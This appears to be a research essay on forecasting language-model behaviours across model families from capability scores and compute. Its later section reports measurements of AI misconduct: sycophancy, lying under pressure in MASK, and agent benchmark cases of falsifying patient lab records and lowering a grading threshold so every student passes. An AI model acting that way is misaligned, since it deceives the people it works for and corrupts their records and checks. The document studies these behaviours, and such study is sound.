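A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. It controls what the model sees, which tools it has, and how it keeps track of earlier steps. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark in a plain harness and 99% in one that helps it keep track of long tasks.

If the benchmark has the slope Epoch gives ARC-AGI, a score of 60% would put the model about 2 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99% would put it about 22 points above. That gap of about 20 points is as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index would move much less, because other benchmarks would pull the overall score back and the noise formula would discount the 99%. For a model with only a few scores, though, the choice of harness could move the index more than a new release would.

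Much of the index's data comes from outside sources, and Ho and colleagues note that these generally don't use the same harness for every model. According to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch also takes each model's best score on each benchmark across its reasoning settings. The index therefore reflects each model's best performance, while the behaviour may have been measured at a default setting. Testing the behaviour at the setting that produced the score is safer, as is running a small set of benchmarks on every model in one harness and building the score from those.

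### When the score contains the behaviour

If a benchmark set includes the behaviour being forecast, the fit is partly circular. Ruan and colleagues include TruthfulQA in their set. Suppose someone uses their three components to predict how often models answer truthfully, and measures this with TruthfulQA. The components reproduce about 97% of the variance in all eight benchmarks together, and TruthfulQA is one of the eight, so the prediction would probably look excellent even if nothing else in the set had any bearing on truthfulness. (It isn't certain to, because benchmarks with more variance count for more in the 97%, and TruthfulQA may be one of those with less.)

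Elsewhere, Ruan's team removed GSM8K from the benchmarks behind the capability score before forecasting arithmetic tasks and the effect of step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K. An analyst should remove both the benchmark that measures the behaviour being forecast and any near-duplicates. If the behaviour is truthfulness, for example, a second truthfulness test would let the same information back into the score.

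Removing the offending benchmark from a published index requires refitting the whole index, because that benchmark's scores also influenced the difficulties of the other benchmarks and the capabilities of the models. This is feasible for Ho and colleagues' index because they have published their code, but a model with only four usable scores could drop out if one is removed. Cai's team also includes TruthfulQA, which in their fit draws mainly on the instruction-following skill. Anyone forecasting truthfulness from that skill would have to leave TruthfulQA out and estimate the link again.

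## Testing whether a fit carries over to unseen model families

Newer models tend to have more training compute, lower loss and higher benchmark scores than older ones, and developers have also improved other things, such as data filtering and post-training. If a behaviour became more common over the same years, it will follow a fairly smooth curve against compute, loss or benchmark score. A good fit to past models is therefore weak evidence that the analyst has chosen the right predictor.

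*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plots the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla models against compute, parameter count and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on WikiText103, a set of Wikipedia text. The curves for compute and perplexity look alike. The paper attributes this to the close correlation between the two measures in those models, and warns that the correlation may not last. It concludes that no single measure captures scale adequately and that abilities probably depend on many correlated variables.

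"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists the smallest model in each family that did clearly better than guessing on MMLU: GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and 3.1×10^23 FLOP of training compute, Gopher with 280 billion and 5.0×10^23, and Chinchilla with 70 billion and 5.0×10^23. The parameter counts differ by up to a factor of 4 and the compute by only 1.6, which favours compute as the independent variable. But the three entries cover different sets of MMLU topics. Each model is also the largest in its family, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between it and the next size down.

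Compute is a worse predictor of performance in another example from Wei and colleagues. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, Google's PaLM 62B did better than chance, while LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B did not, even though both had more parameters and more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM 62B may have had better training data or a better architecture, but nobody has trained the models needed to check this because it would cost too much.

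Only models on which the predictors disagree can show which predictor is better. The tests below are ways of finding such models.

### Matching models on one predictor

An analyst can take models from different families with nearly the same value of one predictor and compare their behaviour. The data that Ruan and colleagues collected for their capability scores include four models whose training compute differs by less than 20%:

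| Model | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | HellaSwag | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 66 billion | 7.1×10^22 | 76.3 | 27.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 7.2×10^22 | 71.8 | 41.8 | 23.2 |
| Llama 13B | 13 billion | 7.8×10^22 | 80.9 | 47.6 | 15.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 8.4×10^22 | 77.7 | 43.8 | 12.8 |

The four models' HellaSwag scores are within about 9 points of each other, so compute predicts common sense fairly well here. It fails to predict code scores, which range from 1 to 23. OPT-66B, the oldest of the four, is also far behind on MMLU, as one would expect if training recipes improve over time.

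The analyst should then match models on the rival predictor, for example the MMLU score. Llama 13B, MPT-30B and Qwen1.5-1.8B have similar MMLU scores of 47.6, 48.0 and 46.7, although MPT-30B used about seven times as much compute as Qwen1.5-1.8B. On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, they score 80.9, 82.4 and 61.4. Similar MMLU scores therefore don't imply similar common sense, which is a reason to build a capability score from several benchmarks.

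Few existing models match naturally, and those that do still differ in data, architecture and age. Researchers can avoid these problems by training models for the purpose. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) uses 255 such models, trained at fixed compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, with 85 on each of three pretraining datasets. At each budget, the models differ only in their data and in how compute is split between parameters and tokens. But even the largest budget was about 800 times smaller than the compute used to train Llama 2 7B.

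### Leaving out whole families

The most direct test of transfer is to fit the trend to all families but one, predict the results of the family left out, and repeat this for every family. Holding out single models at random is too easy a test. If Llama 2 7B and 70B are both in the fit, the fit already reflects Llama 2's family offset, and predicting the 13B model is only interpolation.

Most work on scaling laws does not address the harder problem of extrapolating to unseen model families. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024), extrapolating a scaling law typically requires models from one family, with the same architecture and training distribution.

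In an example with invented numbers, families A and B each have three sizes, and the behaviour follows logit(p) = −4 + 0.1 × score exactly.

| Compute (FLOP) | Score of A | Behaviour in A | Score of B | Behaviour in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 10 | 5% | 20 | 12% |
| 10^24 | 20 | 12% | 30 | 27% |
| 10^25 | 30 | 27% | 40 | 50% |

Suppose the analyst has only family A. Its score rises by 10 for every factor of ten in compute, so two fits match the data perfectly:

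- logit(p) = −26 + log₁₀ C
- logit(p) = −4 + 0.1 × score

The data from family A can't distinguish the compute fit from the score fit. For family B's largest model, the compute fit predicts 27% and the score fit predicts 50%, which is the correct value. The score fit is accurate despite extrapolating 10 points beyond the scores it was fitted to, whereas the compute fit is wrong even though the model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, is within its fitted range.

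The same test could have supported the compute fit instead. If the behaviour had depended on compute alone, B's models would have shown it at rates of 5%, 12% and 27%, and the score fit's predictions would have been too high for all three. If an analyst pooled the two families instead of holding one out, the compute line would explain a respectable 73% of the variance in the logits, but it would predict 38% for both of the largest models, which is wrong for each.

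The analyst has to decide what counts as a family. CodeLlama, for instance, is Llama 2 with additional pretraining on code, so holding out Llama 2 while keeping CodeLlama in the fit leaks information about the held-out family. Holding out every model from one developer is a stricter test, since a developer's successive families often share data and methods.

The analyst has to redo every fitted step, including the principal components and any filling-in of missing scores, without the held-out models, as Ruan and colleagues did. It is also better to average errors within each family, then across families, because otherwise a family with eight sizes counts four times as much as one with two.

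When loss is the independent variable, the held-out family will usually have different pretraining data, which shifts the relation between loss and behaviour. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) partly addresses this with a method for translating scaling laws from one dataset to another. In experiments with six pretraining datasets and 11 downstream tasks, combining several datasets gave better predictions for a new dataset than fitting each separately.

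### Fitting on weak models and predicting strong ones

Forecasts are mostly about models stronger than any in the data, so the held-out models should be stronger than the fitted ones. The analyst sets a capability cutoff, fits the trend to the models below it and predicts the behaviour of those above. Holding out entire families of strong models combines this with the previous test and most closely imitates a real forecast.

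Kearns used a version of this to compare his model with principal components. He held out one benchmark at a time, learned how capabilities relate to scores on it from the weakest 80% of models, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. He compared predictions rather than goodness of fit because principal component analysis is not a statistical model that the data could contradict, so the usual tests of fit don't apply to it.

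The cutoff between the models used for fitting and those held out can be a compute budget or a score on the behaviour itself. With a cutoff on score, a correct fit will seem to underestimate the held-out models, because their high scores are partly due to luck. A cutoff on compute avoids this, but it can't be applied to models whose compute is known only to the developer.

Sometimes every model below the cutoff performs at chance, as Du's 28 small models did on the hard tasks. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 and Chinchilla were no better than chance at any size, up to about 5×10^23 FLOP, but PaLM 540B, at about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, was better than chance. Repeating the test with different cutoffs therefore helps show how early a fit becomes usable.

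### Registering predictions before the models appear

When testing a fit on existing models, an analyst can try several versions and keep the one that does best. Ruan's team used three principal components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. That choice is reasonable, but it gave the held-out models some influence on the method. Analysts can prevent this by publishing the fitted formula before the next models exist.

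Ruan and colleagues did so in May 2024, and in September they checked the formulas on 20 models from eight families released in the meantime. Their formula for two-digit multiplication, with each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

logit(p) = 1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC-Challenge + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 WinoGrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00

Anyone can put a new model's scores into it. For Llama 2 7B it gives 43% and for Llama 2 70B 88%.

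Writing out the formula for multiplication also shows that, oddly, its largest weight is on XWinograd, a set of pronoun puzzles in several languages. XWinograd is probably a proxy for something else that separates strong models from weak ones in this sample. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, its weight is 34.27, so measuring a model's XWinograd score two points too high would turn a prediction that should be 50% into 66%. Predictions for a model family trained on an unusual mix of languages could be badly off for the same reason.

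Ruan's team registered the link between benchmark scores and behaviour, but not the scores of future models. Their check therefore shows whether models with equal scores behave alike. It doesn't show whether those scores could have been predicted.

### Errors to report and baselines to beat

The basic measure of how well a fit carries over is its root-mean-square error on held-out models, in percentage points. In the constructed example, the compute fit on A misses B's models by 7, 15 and 23 points, so its root-mean-square error is 16.4 points.

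The errors are also worth reporting in logits. In the example, they are exactly 1 for all three models, which shows that B has a constant family offset. Errors in percentage points hide this because the same offset is small near 0% and large near 50%. For each held-out family, the average signed error estimates the family offset. Several small errors with random signs are much less worrying than one family that is consistently 15 points too high.

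R², the usual summary of a fit, is a poor choice here. It doesn't measure transfer when computed on the fitted models, and it is unstable on a small test set because it divides by the variance of a few results. Ruan and colleagues therefore avoided it and reported mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

A fit's error on an unseen family is informative only when compared with the error of a simpler method. The simplest baseline assumes that nothing changes and gives every new model the rate of the strongest model in the fit. In the example, it predicts 27% for all three of B's models, and its error is 15.9 points. The compute fit's error is 16.4 points, so it predicts B slightly worse than the baseline does, even though it fits A perfectly.

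A trend fitted to release date alone is a useful second baseline. If compute doesn't predict held-out models better than release date does, the analyst has learned only that models improve over time. Capability scores take more work to obtain than compute figures, so they should have to predict better than both compute and release date.

Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to the best accuracy that post-training can reach, and compared it with a baseline that ignored compute. On data outside the fit, the curve had a calibration error of 2.2%, against 3.6% for the baseline. Including compute improved the predictions, but someone who saw only the 2.2% would overestimate how much.

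### Components against compute and size

Ruan and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a capability score and simpler predictors. They fitted 47 pretrained models that had been trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4×10^22 FLOP) and predicted 30 others, nearly all of which had used more. They tested the predictions on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei's team had called emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of Llama 2 7B's compute because too many of the fitted models would otherwise have been near 100% accuracy.

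The table converts the mean squared errors into percentage points. The "later models" columns come from the updated paper, which adds the 20 models released after May 2024. The errors on the fitted models did not change between versions, so the differences probably come from the added models.

| Task | Compute | Components | Compute, with later models | Components, with later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
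| Unscrambling words | 11 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 10 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 | 35 | 10 |

Fits on the components had between a third and a little over half the error of fits on compute, and they kept that advantage on the later models. Fits on parameter count did worse than both. An error of 10 or 13 points is still large for someone who has to decide whether a model can do a task reliably.

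This test involves less transfer between families than the number of families suggests. Going by the paper's list of models, 17 of the 30 test models, including Llama 2 13B and 70B, have a smaller model from the same family in the fit. The other 13 belong to families with no member below the cutoff: Llama 3, CodeLlama, Qwen, Yi, Mistral and Mixtral. But the fit includes earlier Llama models from Meta, which also made Llama 3 and CodeLlama, and three sizes of Qwen1.5 from Alibaba, which also made Qwen. Only the two Yi models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral come from developers with no model in the fit.

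The arithmetic tests are stricter. With the lower cutoff, the fit has no Llama, Gemma, MPT or Yi model of any size, and relies mostly on older families such as Pythia, OPT and BLOOM. Compute did worst on these tasks, with errors of 27 and 33 points. The components' errors were also higher than on the language tasks, but by much less. This is the best evidence in the study that a capability score transfers better than compute, though other features of the arithmetic tasks might also explain the gap.

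The choice of cutoff could have favoured the components, so Ruan's team varied it, shrinking the test set from 60% of the models to 5%. They did this with cutoffs on compute and then with cutoffs on accuracy, which gave eight comparisons over the four tasks. In seven of them, fits on three components had a much lower overall error than fits on compute or size.

Compute gave reasonable predictions in some cases, such as the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks. Averaging possibly helped by cancelling the peculiarities of single tasks. Predictions from compute failed for the Phi models, which used synthetic training data, but predictions from the components did not. Ho and colleagues note that an earlier study by David Owen also found benchmark results moderately predictable from compute.

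Fits against compute within a single model family were unreliable. Ruan and colleagues fitted Qwen1.5 alone on the two language tasks and OPT alone on the two arithmetic tasks. For each family, the extrapolation was accurate on one task but not the other. Ruan and colleagues estimate that such a fit usually needs at least five models, which few families have.

The curve predicted from the components also did not closely match the actual results on a task of transcribing text from the phonetic alphabet. Ruan's team suspect that none of their benchmarks covers the skill involved, in which case adding more models would not fix the forecast.

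#### Agents

Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well chat models do as agents on two collections of multi-step tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. For each, they fitted the weaker models and held out the top 10% (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard). The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard, even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points above any model in the fit.

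These predictions are good, but they cover very few models. The AgentBench fit also included GPT-3.5, Claude 1 and Claude Instant, so it already contained models from the same developers as the test models. When Ruan's team held out 20% of the models instead of 10%, the predictions were somewhat too low, as one would expect when the test set is chosen by score.

There is no compute fit to compare with for these models, where outsiders would most want one, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the models' compute. Most of the closed models' benchmark scores also came from their developers' reports, not from a single harness.

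#### Chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. To forecast its effect at larger scale, Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K results without it and another to results with it, again using only models up to Llama 2 7B. Their curves are

logit(p) = 1.09x − 4.77 without chain-of-thought

logit(p) = 2.04x − 5.53 with it

where x is log₁₀ of the Llama 2 compute that would match the model, in units of 10^21 FLOP. At the compute of Llama 2 7B these give 6% and 17%. At ten times that compute, they give 17% and 61%. An analyst who measured the benefit on the small model and assumed it would stay at about 10 points would have missed most of the growth.

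Predictions from the components matched the stronger models well, and those from compute and size were less reliable. For the models released later, the registered curve for plain prompting was somewhat off, though it still predicted them better than compute did. All of these tests used pretrained models prompted with worked examples, and the results may not carry over to models trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

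### Compute, parameters with tokens, and reference answers

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared three predictors of a model's chance of solving a mathematics problem in at least one of k attempts. For a pass rate p, they fitted

−ln p = E + c/C^α, from compute

−ln p = E + a/N^β + b/D^γ, from parameters and tokens

−ln p = E + K × (−ln q)^κ, from reference answers

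In the last formula, q is the average probability the model gives to the benchmark's worked solutions. All the constants depend on k.

The team tested eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using several checkpoints of each. The test set had 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. They fitted each formula to the checkpoints below a compute limit, used it to predict the performance of the finished Pythia-12B, and repeated this with progressively higher limits.

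Compute, reference answers, and the formula with parameters and tokens all predicted Pythia-12B about equally well. Compute did slightly worse when k was small, and reference answers did slightly worse when k was large. The formula fit the checkpoints more closely than compute did, but it did not predict Pythia-12B significantly better. A closer fit is unsurprising because the formula has five constants and compute has three, so an analyst who compared only the fits would have chosen the formula for the wrong reason.

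The formulas differed more in how early their constants settled. On GSM8K, the constants in the compute formula and the parameters-and-tokens formula reached their final values only once the fit included models within 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The constants in the reference-answer formula were already stable with models using about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. Early stability would help a forecaster who has only small models, because a long extrapolation is hard to trust if its exponent keeps changing as data arrive.

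But this did not hold on the second benchmark, MATH, where the exponent for reference answers was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, compared with three for compute. Schaeffer's team don't know what determines this. Stable constants also did not lead to better predictions, even on GSM8K.

Reference answers are an unusual predictor because the probability q is measured on the same problems as the pass rate, so it is much closer to the behaviour than loss on ordinary text is. To use the formula for a new model, someone has to train the model first and measure q on it.

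Schaeffer's team compared the three predictors only within the Pythia family, because they knew of no other public family that covers so many sizes, training lengths and orders of magnitude with known token counts. All the models share data and architecture, and when the compute limit is high, the fit even includes earlier checkpoints of Pythia-12B itself. The study therefore can't show whether any of the three predictors transfers to other families.

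Its mathematics does suggest one way in which compute could fail to. Schaeffer's team prove that the compute formula is what the formula with parameters and tokens becomes if every developer splits compute in the best way, with α = 1/(1/β + 1/γ). If a developer uses r times the best number of parameters, and so 1/r times the best number of tokens, the term c/C^α grows by a factor

Φ = (γ r^(−β) + β r^γ)/(β + γ)

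and the model performs like a well-balanced one with Φ^(−1/α) times its compute.

If β and γ are both 0.5, α is 0.25. A developer who uses four times the best number of parameters then gets Φ = 1.25, so the model performs like one trained with 1.25^(−4), or 41%, of its compute. A second developer who splits compute well would get better models at every budget. The gap would look like a family offset on a plot against compute, even if both developers had identical data and algorithms. Adding N and D as separate predictors would remove this offset, but not one that comes from better data.

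### Which comparisons crossed families

| Test | Predictors | Models predicted | New to the fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, stronger models | Components, compute, size | 30 | 13 from new families, 4 from new developers |
| Ruan and colleagues, later models | Components, compute | 20 | New releases, many from developers already in the fit |
| Ruan and colleagues, agents | Components | GPT-4 and Claude 2 | No, earlier models from both developers were in the fit |
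| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* | Compute, parameters with tokens, reference answers | Pythia-12B | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Parameters and tokens, with family terms | Larger sizes such as Qwen2-72B | No, smaller sizes were in the fit |

The results from Cai's team are the relevant ones for a forecaster who can test smaller models from the same family, but they provide little evidence about a developer's first model.

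None of these tests includes pretraining loss on ordinary text. The evidence for using loss across developers comes from correlations over models that were all in the fit, and none of these studies held out a family to measure the loss trend's error on it. The evidence for using capability scores instead of compute is stronger, but it comes mainly from one group's work with open models from 2024 and earlier. Before relying on it for current models, an analyst would do well to repeat the test on them, leaving out one developer at a time.

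## Checking whether the result holds for dispositions as well as abilities

The evidence that a capability score transfers between model families comes from tests of abilities such as arithmetic, unscrambling words and finishing multi-step tasks. Many forecasts are instead about dispositions, such as whether a new model will flatter its users, lie when a user wants it to, or falsify a record to hit a target. None of the transfer tests described so far involved predicting dispositions.

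### Why a capability score might or might not work

There are three reasons to expect the score to help predict dispositions. Some dispositions depend on an ability, since a model can't lie about a fact it doesn't know or exploit a loophole in a script it can't understand. Others may begin in pretraining, where a stronger model learns more of the habits in human text, possibly including agreeing with people. Some tests described as measuring "safety" or "truthfulness" mostly measure knowledge, so the score should predict results on them as well as it predicts exam results.

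The result may not hold for dispositions, because post-training is largely meant to change them. Developers do this differently, and the differences barely show up in benchmark scores. An assistant trained to correct mistaken users and one trained to please them might get the same score on MMLU.

A model's dispositions can change even without further training. *Activation steering* alters a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) applies three versions of it to Llama-3.3-70B and tests the model's honesty under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, a gain of 1.0 to 1.3 logits, while the model's parameter count, training compute and pretraining loss stayed the same.

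Both arguments can be partly right. One line through all the model families is enough for a forecast if the behaviour changes much more as the score rises than it varies between developers whose models have the same score. If the variation between developers is larger, the line is of little use without information about the particular family.

### Safety benchmarks against a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement of this kind in *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks allow this, because scores that rise with general capability will improve without any work on safety.

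The capability score is the first principal component of models' results on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and HellaSwag. Each benchmark's results were first scaled to the same mean and variance, so that no benchmark would dominate just because its scores were more spread out. The score was computed separately for 27 pretrained models and 26 chat models, and it captured 78.3% of the variance in the first group and 70.8% in the second. Among the chat models, it ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

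They then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, flipped the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated their Spearman correlation with the capability score. They also calculated the correlation with training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with compute |
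|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge model prefers | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows few stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resists an automated jailbreak | −28.4% | −9.2% |
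| MACHIAVELLI | Acts ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, two ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other across the chat models. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low.

The strongest positive and negative correlations in the table come from tests of what models know. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, and WMDP is a knowledge exam with the sign reversed. TruthfulQA behaves like an exam, although it appears to test a disposition. None of these three is among the 12 benchmarks used to compute the capability score, so their strong correlations with it are not circular.

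Sycophancy, which is a disposition, also correlates strongly with capability. The negative sign means that more capable chat models repeated the user's preferred answer more often. In absolute terms, the correlation is about as strong as the average one between two ability benchmarks. The figure for pretrained models was almost the same, −65.6%, which suggests that the trend exists before post-training. But with only 26 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −40% and −80%, and models from the same family are not independent evidence.

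Scores on MACHIAVELLI correlated moderately with capability but varied little between models, so predicting the average for every new model would be almost as accurate as using the capability score. Correlations on the remaining tests of bias and jailbreak resistance were low.

These results don't show that a fitted line would predict sycophancy in an unseen family. The correlations compare only ranks, Ren's team held no family out, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. But the study gives analysts a quick first check on a new behaviour. Ren's team warns against relying on a benchmark's description instead, because it found that intuitive arguments were often wrong about which tests track capability.

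### Honesty and training compute

Honesty differs from accuracy, because a model can know the truth and say something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure the two separately on 1,500 examples, each built around a statement with a known answer. They ask the model about the statement several times in neutral terms to find out what it believes. They also give it a prompt that pressures it to say something false, for example in a press statement. If its answer under pressure contradicts its belief, they count the answer as a lie.

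Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, training compute had a Spearman correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, defined as 100% minus the rate of lies. The ability and the disposition therefore had opposite trends against the same predictor, on the same models and questions. Ren and colleagues conclude that design decisions and fine-tuning probably explain why some models are more honest.

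The rates for individual models support that. Llama 3.1 405B lied in 28.0% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 33.4%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. DeepSeek-V3 lied in 53.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 42.9%, although DeepSeek trained both from the same pretrained model. That difference of about 0.4 logits must come from post-training or from how the models reason before answering.

The negative correlation may still be partly an ability effect, because MASK can't record a lie if a model has no consistent belief about a statement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models each lie half the time when they have a belief, but the weaker model has beliefs on 60% of the statements and the stronger on 90%. MASK would record lies on 30% of statements for the weaker model and 45% for the stronger, so the stronger would look less honest despite having the same tendency to lie.

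An analyst with the raw results can separate the two effects by writing

P(lie) = P(has a belief) × P(lies, given a belief)

and fitting a trend to each factor. The first factor is an ability, so a capability score should predict it fairly well. The second is the disposition, and it's where one should expect differences between developers. The same approach works for other behaviours that require an ability, as long as the test records whether the model could have done the thing in question.

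### Agents under pressure to hit a target

More recent evidence comes from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models working as agents break ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target. The benchmark dates from December 2025, but the rates below come from the paper's 2026 revision. Each of the 40 scenarios has one version that demands the target and another that only makes it attractive. In one scenario, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 met the quota by overwriting the lab results of the other 25 patients in the database.

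A panel of four models scores each run, and Li's team counts the run as a violation if the median score indicates deliberate misconduct. Rates for the 12 models ranged from 0% to 62.8%. Li's team also compared a smaller and a larger model in two families, assuming that the developer trained both in the same way:

| Model | Violations | 95% interval | Violations the model later judged unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
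| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 17.5–41.2% | 14 of 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 23.8–50.0% | 26 of 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.8% | 30.0–57.5% | 25 of 35 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 28.8% | 16.2–42.5% | 22 of 23 |

The larger model misbehaved more than the smaller one in gpt-oss and less in Qwen3.6. But the ability to recognise misconduct grew with size in both families. When Li's team asked each model to judge records of its own violations, the larger one recognised more of them as unethical (last column).

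The intervals overlap, but comparing the same run on the small and large models gives a more sensitive test. In gpt-oss, 10 of the 80 runs went from safe with the small model to unsafe with the large one, and 4 went the other way. If size made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. In Qwen3.6, 1 run got worse and 13 got better, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. Both percentages are somewhat too small because they treat the two versions of a scenario as independent. The improvement in Qwen3.6 is therefore much better established than the deterioration in gpt-oss.

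Li and colleagues suggest that greater ability can make a model's behaviour better or worse. In a school scenario with a required pass rate of 85%, gpt-oss-20b ran the grading script and accepted the real result of 71%. The 120B model read the script, found that it could set the passing grade, and lowered it until every student passed. In a medical scenario with a $500 cost limit, Qwen3.6-27B left out a CT scan for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever. The larger Qwen model recognised a possible surgical emergency and ordered the scan, exceeding the limit.

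Violation rates differed more between developers than between model sizes. Among the proprietary models, the rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 21.2% for GPT-5.5, 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 are 1.8 logits apart, while those for the two sizes of gpt-oss are 0.3 apart. Differences in capability could explain some of the gap between developers, but all four proprietary models were among the strongest at the time.

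A low rate doesn't always mean a good disposition either. Llama-4-Maverick's violation rate was 16.2%, lower than GPT-5.5's, but its average severity score was much higher, at 1.68 against 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 5. Many of its runs probably scored 1 or 2, and a score of 2 can mean negligence or getting stuck without finishing. A stronger model with the same disposition might have committed more deliberate violations.

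The wording of a scenario also had a large effect. Models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when they prepared a journal submission, but in 4.5% when they did a nearly identical task for a grant renewal. Analysts comparing models on a disposition have to use the same scenarios for all of them, because a different mix could change the rates by more than any difference between the models.

### How much work it takes to correct a disposition

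Developers don't have to accept the disposition that pretraining produces, so it helps to know how hard it is to change. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint, measures this as an "alignment burden", the amount of training needed to bring an unwanted behaviour down to a fixed target. The burden is modelled as

B(N) = a × N^α

where N is the parameter count and each behaviour has its own a and α.

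Canale published the plan before running the main experiment, a pilot on seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B. For each behaviour and size, it worked as follows:

1. Start from the pretrained model and measure the behaviour on two-choice questions.
2. Train a small add-on to the model, with under 2% as many parameters, on examples of the desired behaviour. The original weights don't change.
3. Test the model after 0, 32, 64 and more examples.
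4. Record how many examples it takes to reach the target, provided the model still meets it at the next test and has lost no more than 2 points on MMLU.
5. Convert the examples into compute. Each example costs compute in proportion to N, so the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus 1.

If the exponent is below 1, the correction's share of a budget proportional to N shrinks as N grows. The intervals below account for the five such comparisons Canale made, and the last column shows what the fitted exponent implies for a model 144 times larger.

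| Behaviour | Rate before correction, 0.5B to 72B | Target | Exponent for compute | Compute burden, 72B relative to 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a false answer | 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | 0.8 times |
| Stating a risky disposition | Between 37% and 48% at every size | 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 11 times |
| Agreeing with the user's view | 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | 83 times |

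The risky dispositions are answers that express a wish for power, wealth or survival, or resistance to correction. An agreement rate of 50% would indicate that the user's view had no net effect. Canale classes the sycophancy result as undetermined because the interval for its exponent extends from below 1 to above 1. Adding two more runs at 72B lowered the estimate to 0.83, but the result remained undetermined.

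The burden and the behaviour's rate can trend in opposite directions. Sycophancy became much more common as the models grew, but the three models from 14B upwards typically needed only 128 to 256 examples to reach the target. At 72B, training on those examples reduced agreement from 96% to 55% or less, a shift of about 3 logits. The trend in the pretrained models therefore predicts the rate the developer starts with, while the released model's rate depends mostly on whether the developer made the correction and how far it went.

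The pilot's exponent for false answers is low partly because larger models start close to the target. When Canale changed the target to half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. (The 0.09 uses a slightly different counting rule, which the comparison required.) The burdens also grow faster among the larger models. For risky dispositions, the exponent was 0.71 when the fit started at 3B, and a curved fit gave a local exponent near 1 at 72B. Extrapolating with the exponent of 0.48 beyond 72B would therefore probably underestimate the work.

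Canale repeated the experiment for two of the behaviours on Qwen3, from 0.6B to 14B, and again found exponents below 1. The result for dispositions depended on the smallest model. All the tests use two-choice questions, so a model could partly learn the format instead of changing its disposition. The sycophancy items come from only 55 distinct questions. The pilot is therefore good evidence that burdens differ between behaviours, but weak evidence for the exact value of any exponent.

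### Adding an offset for the family

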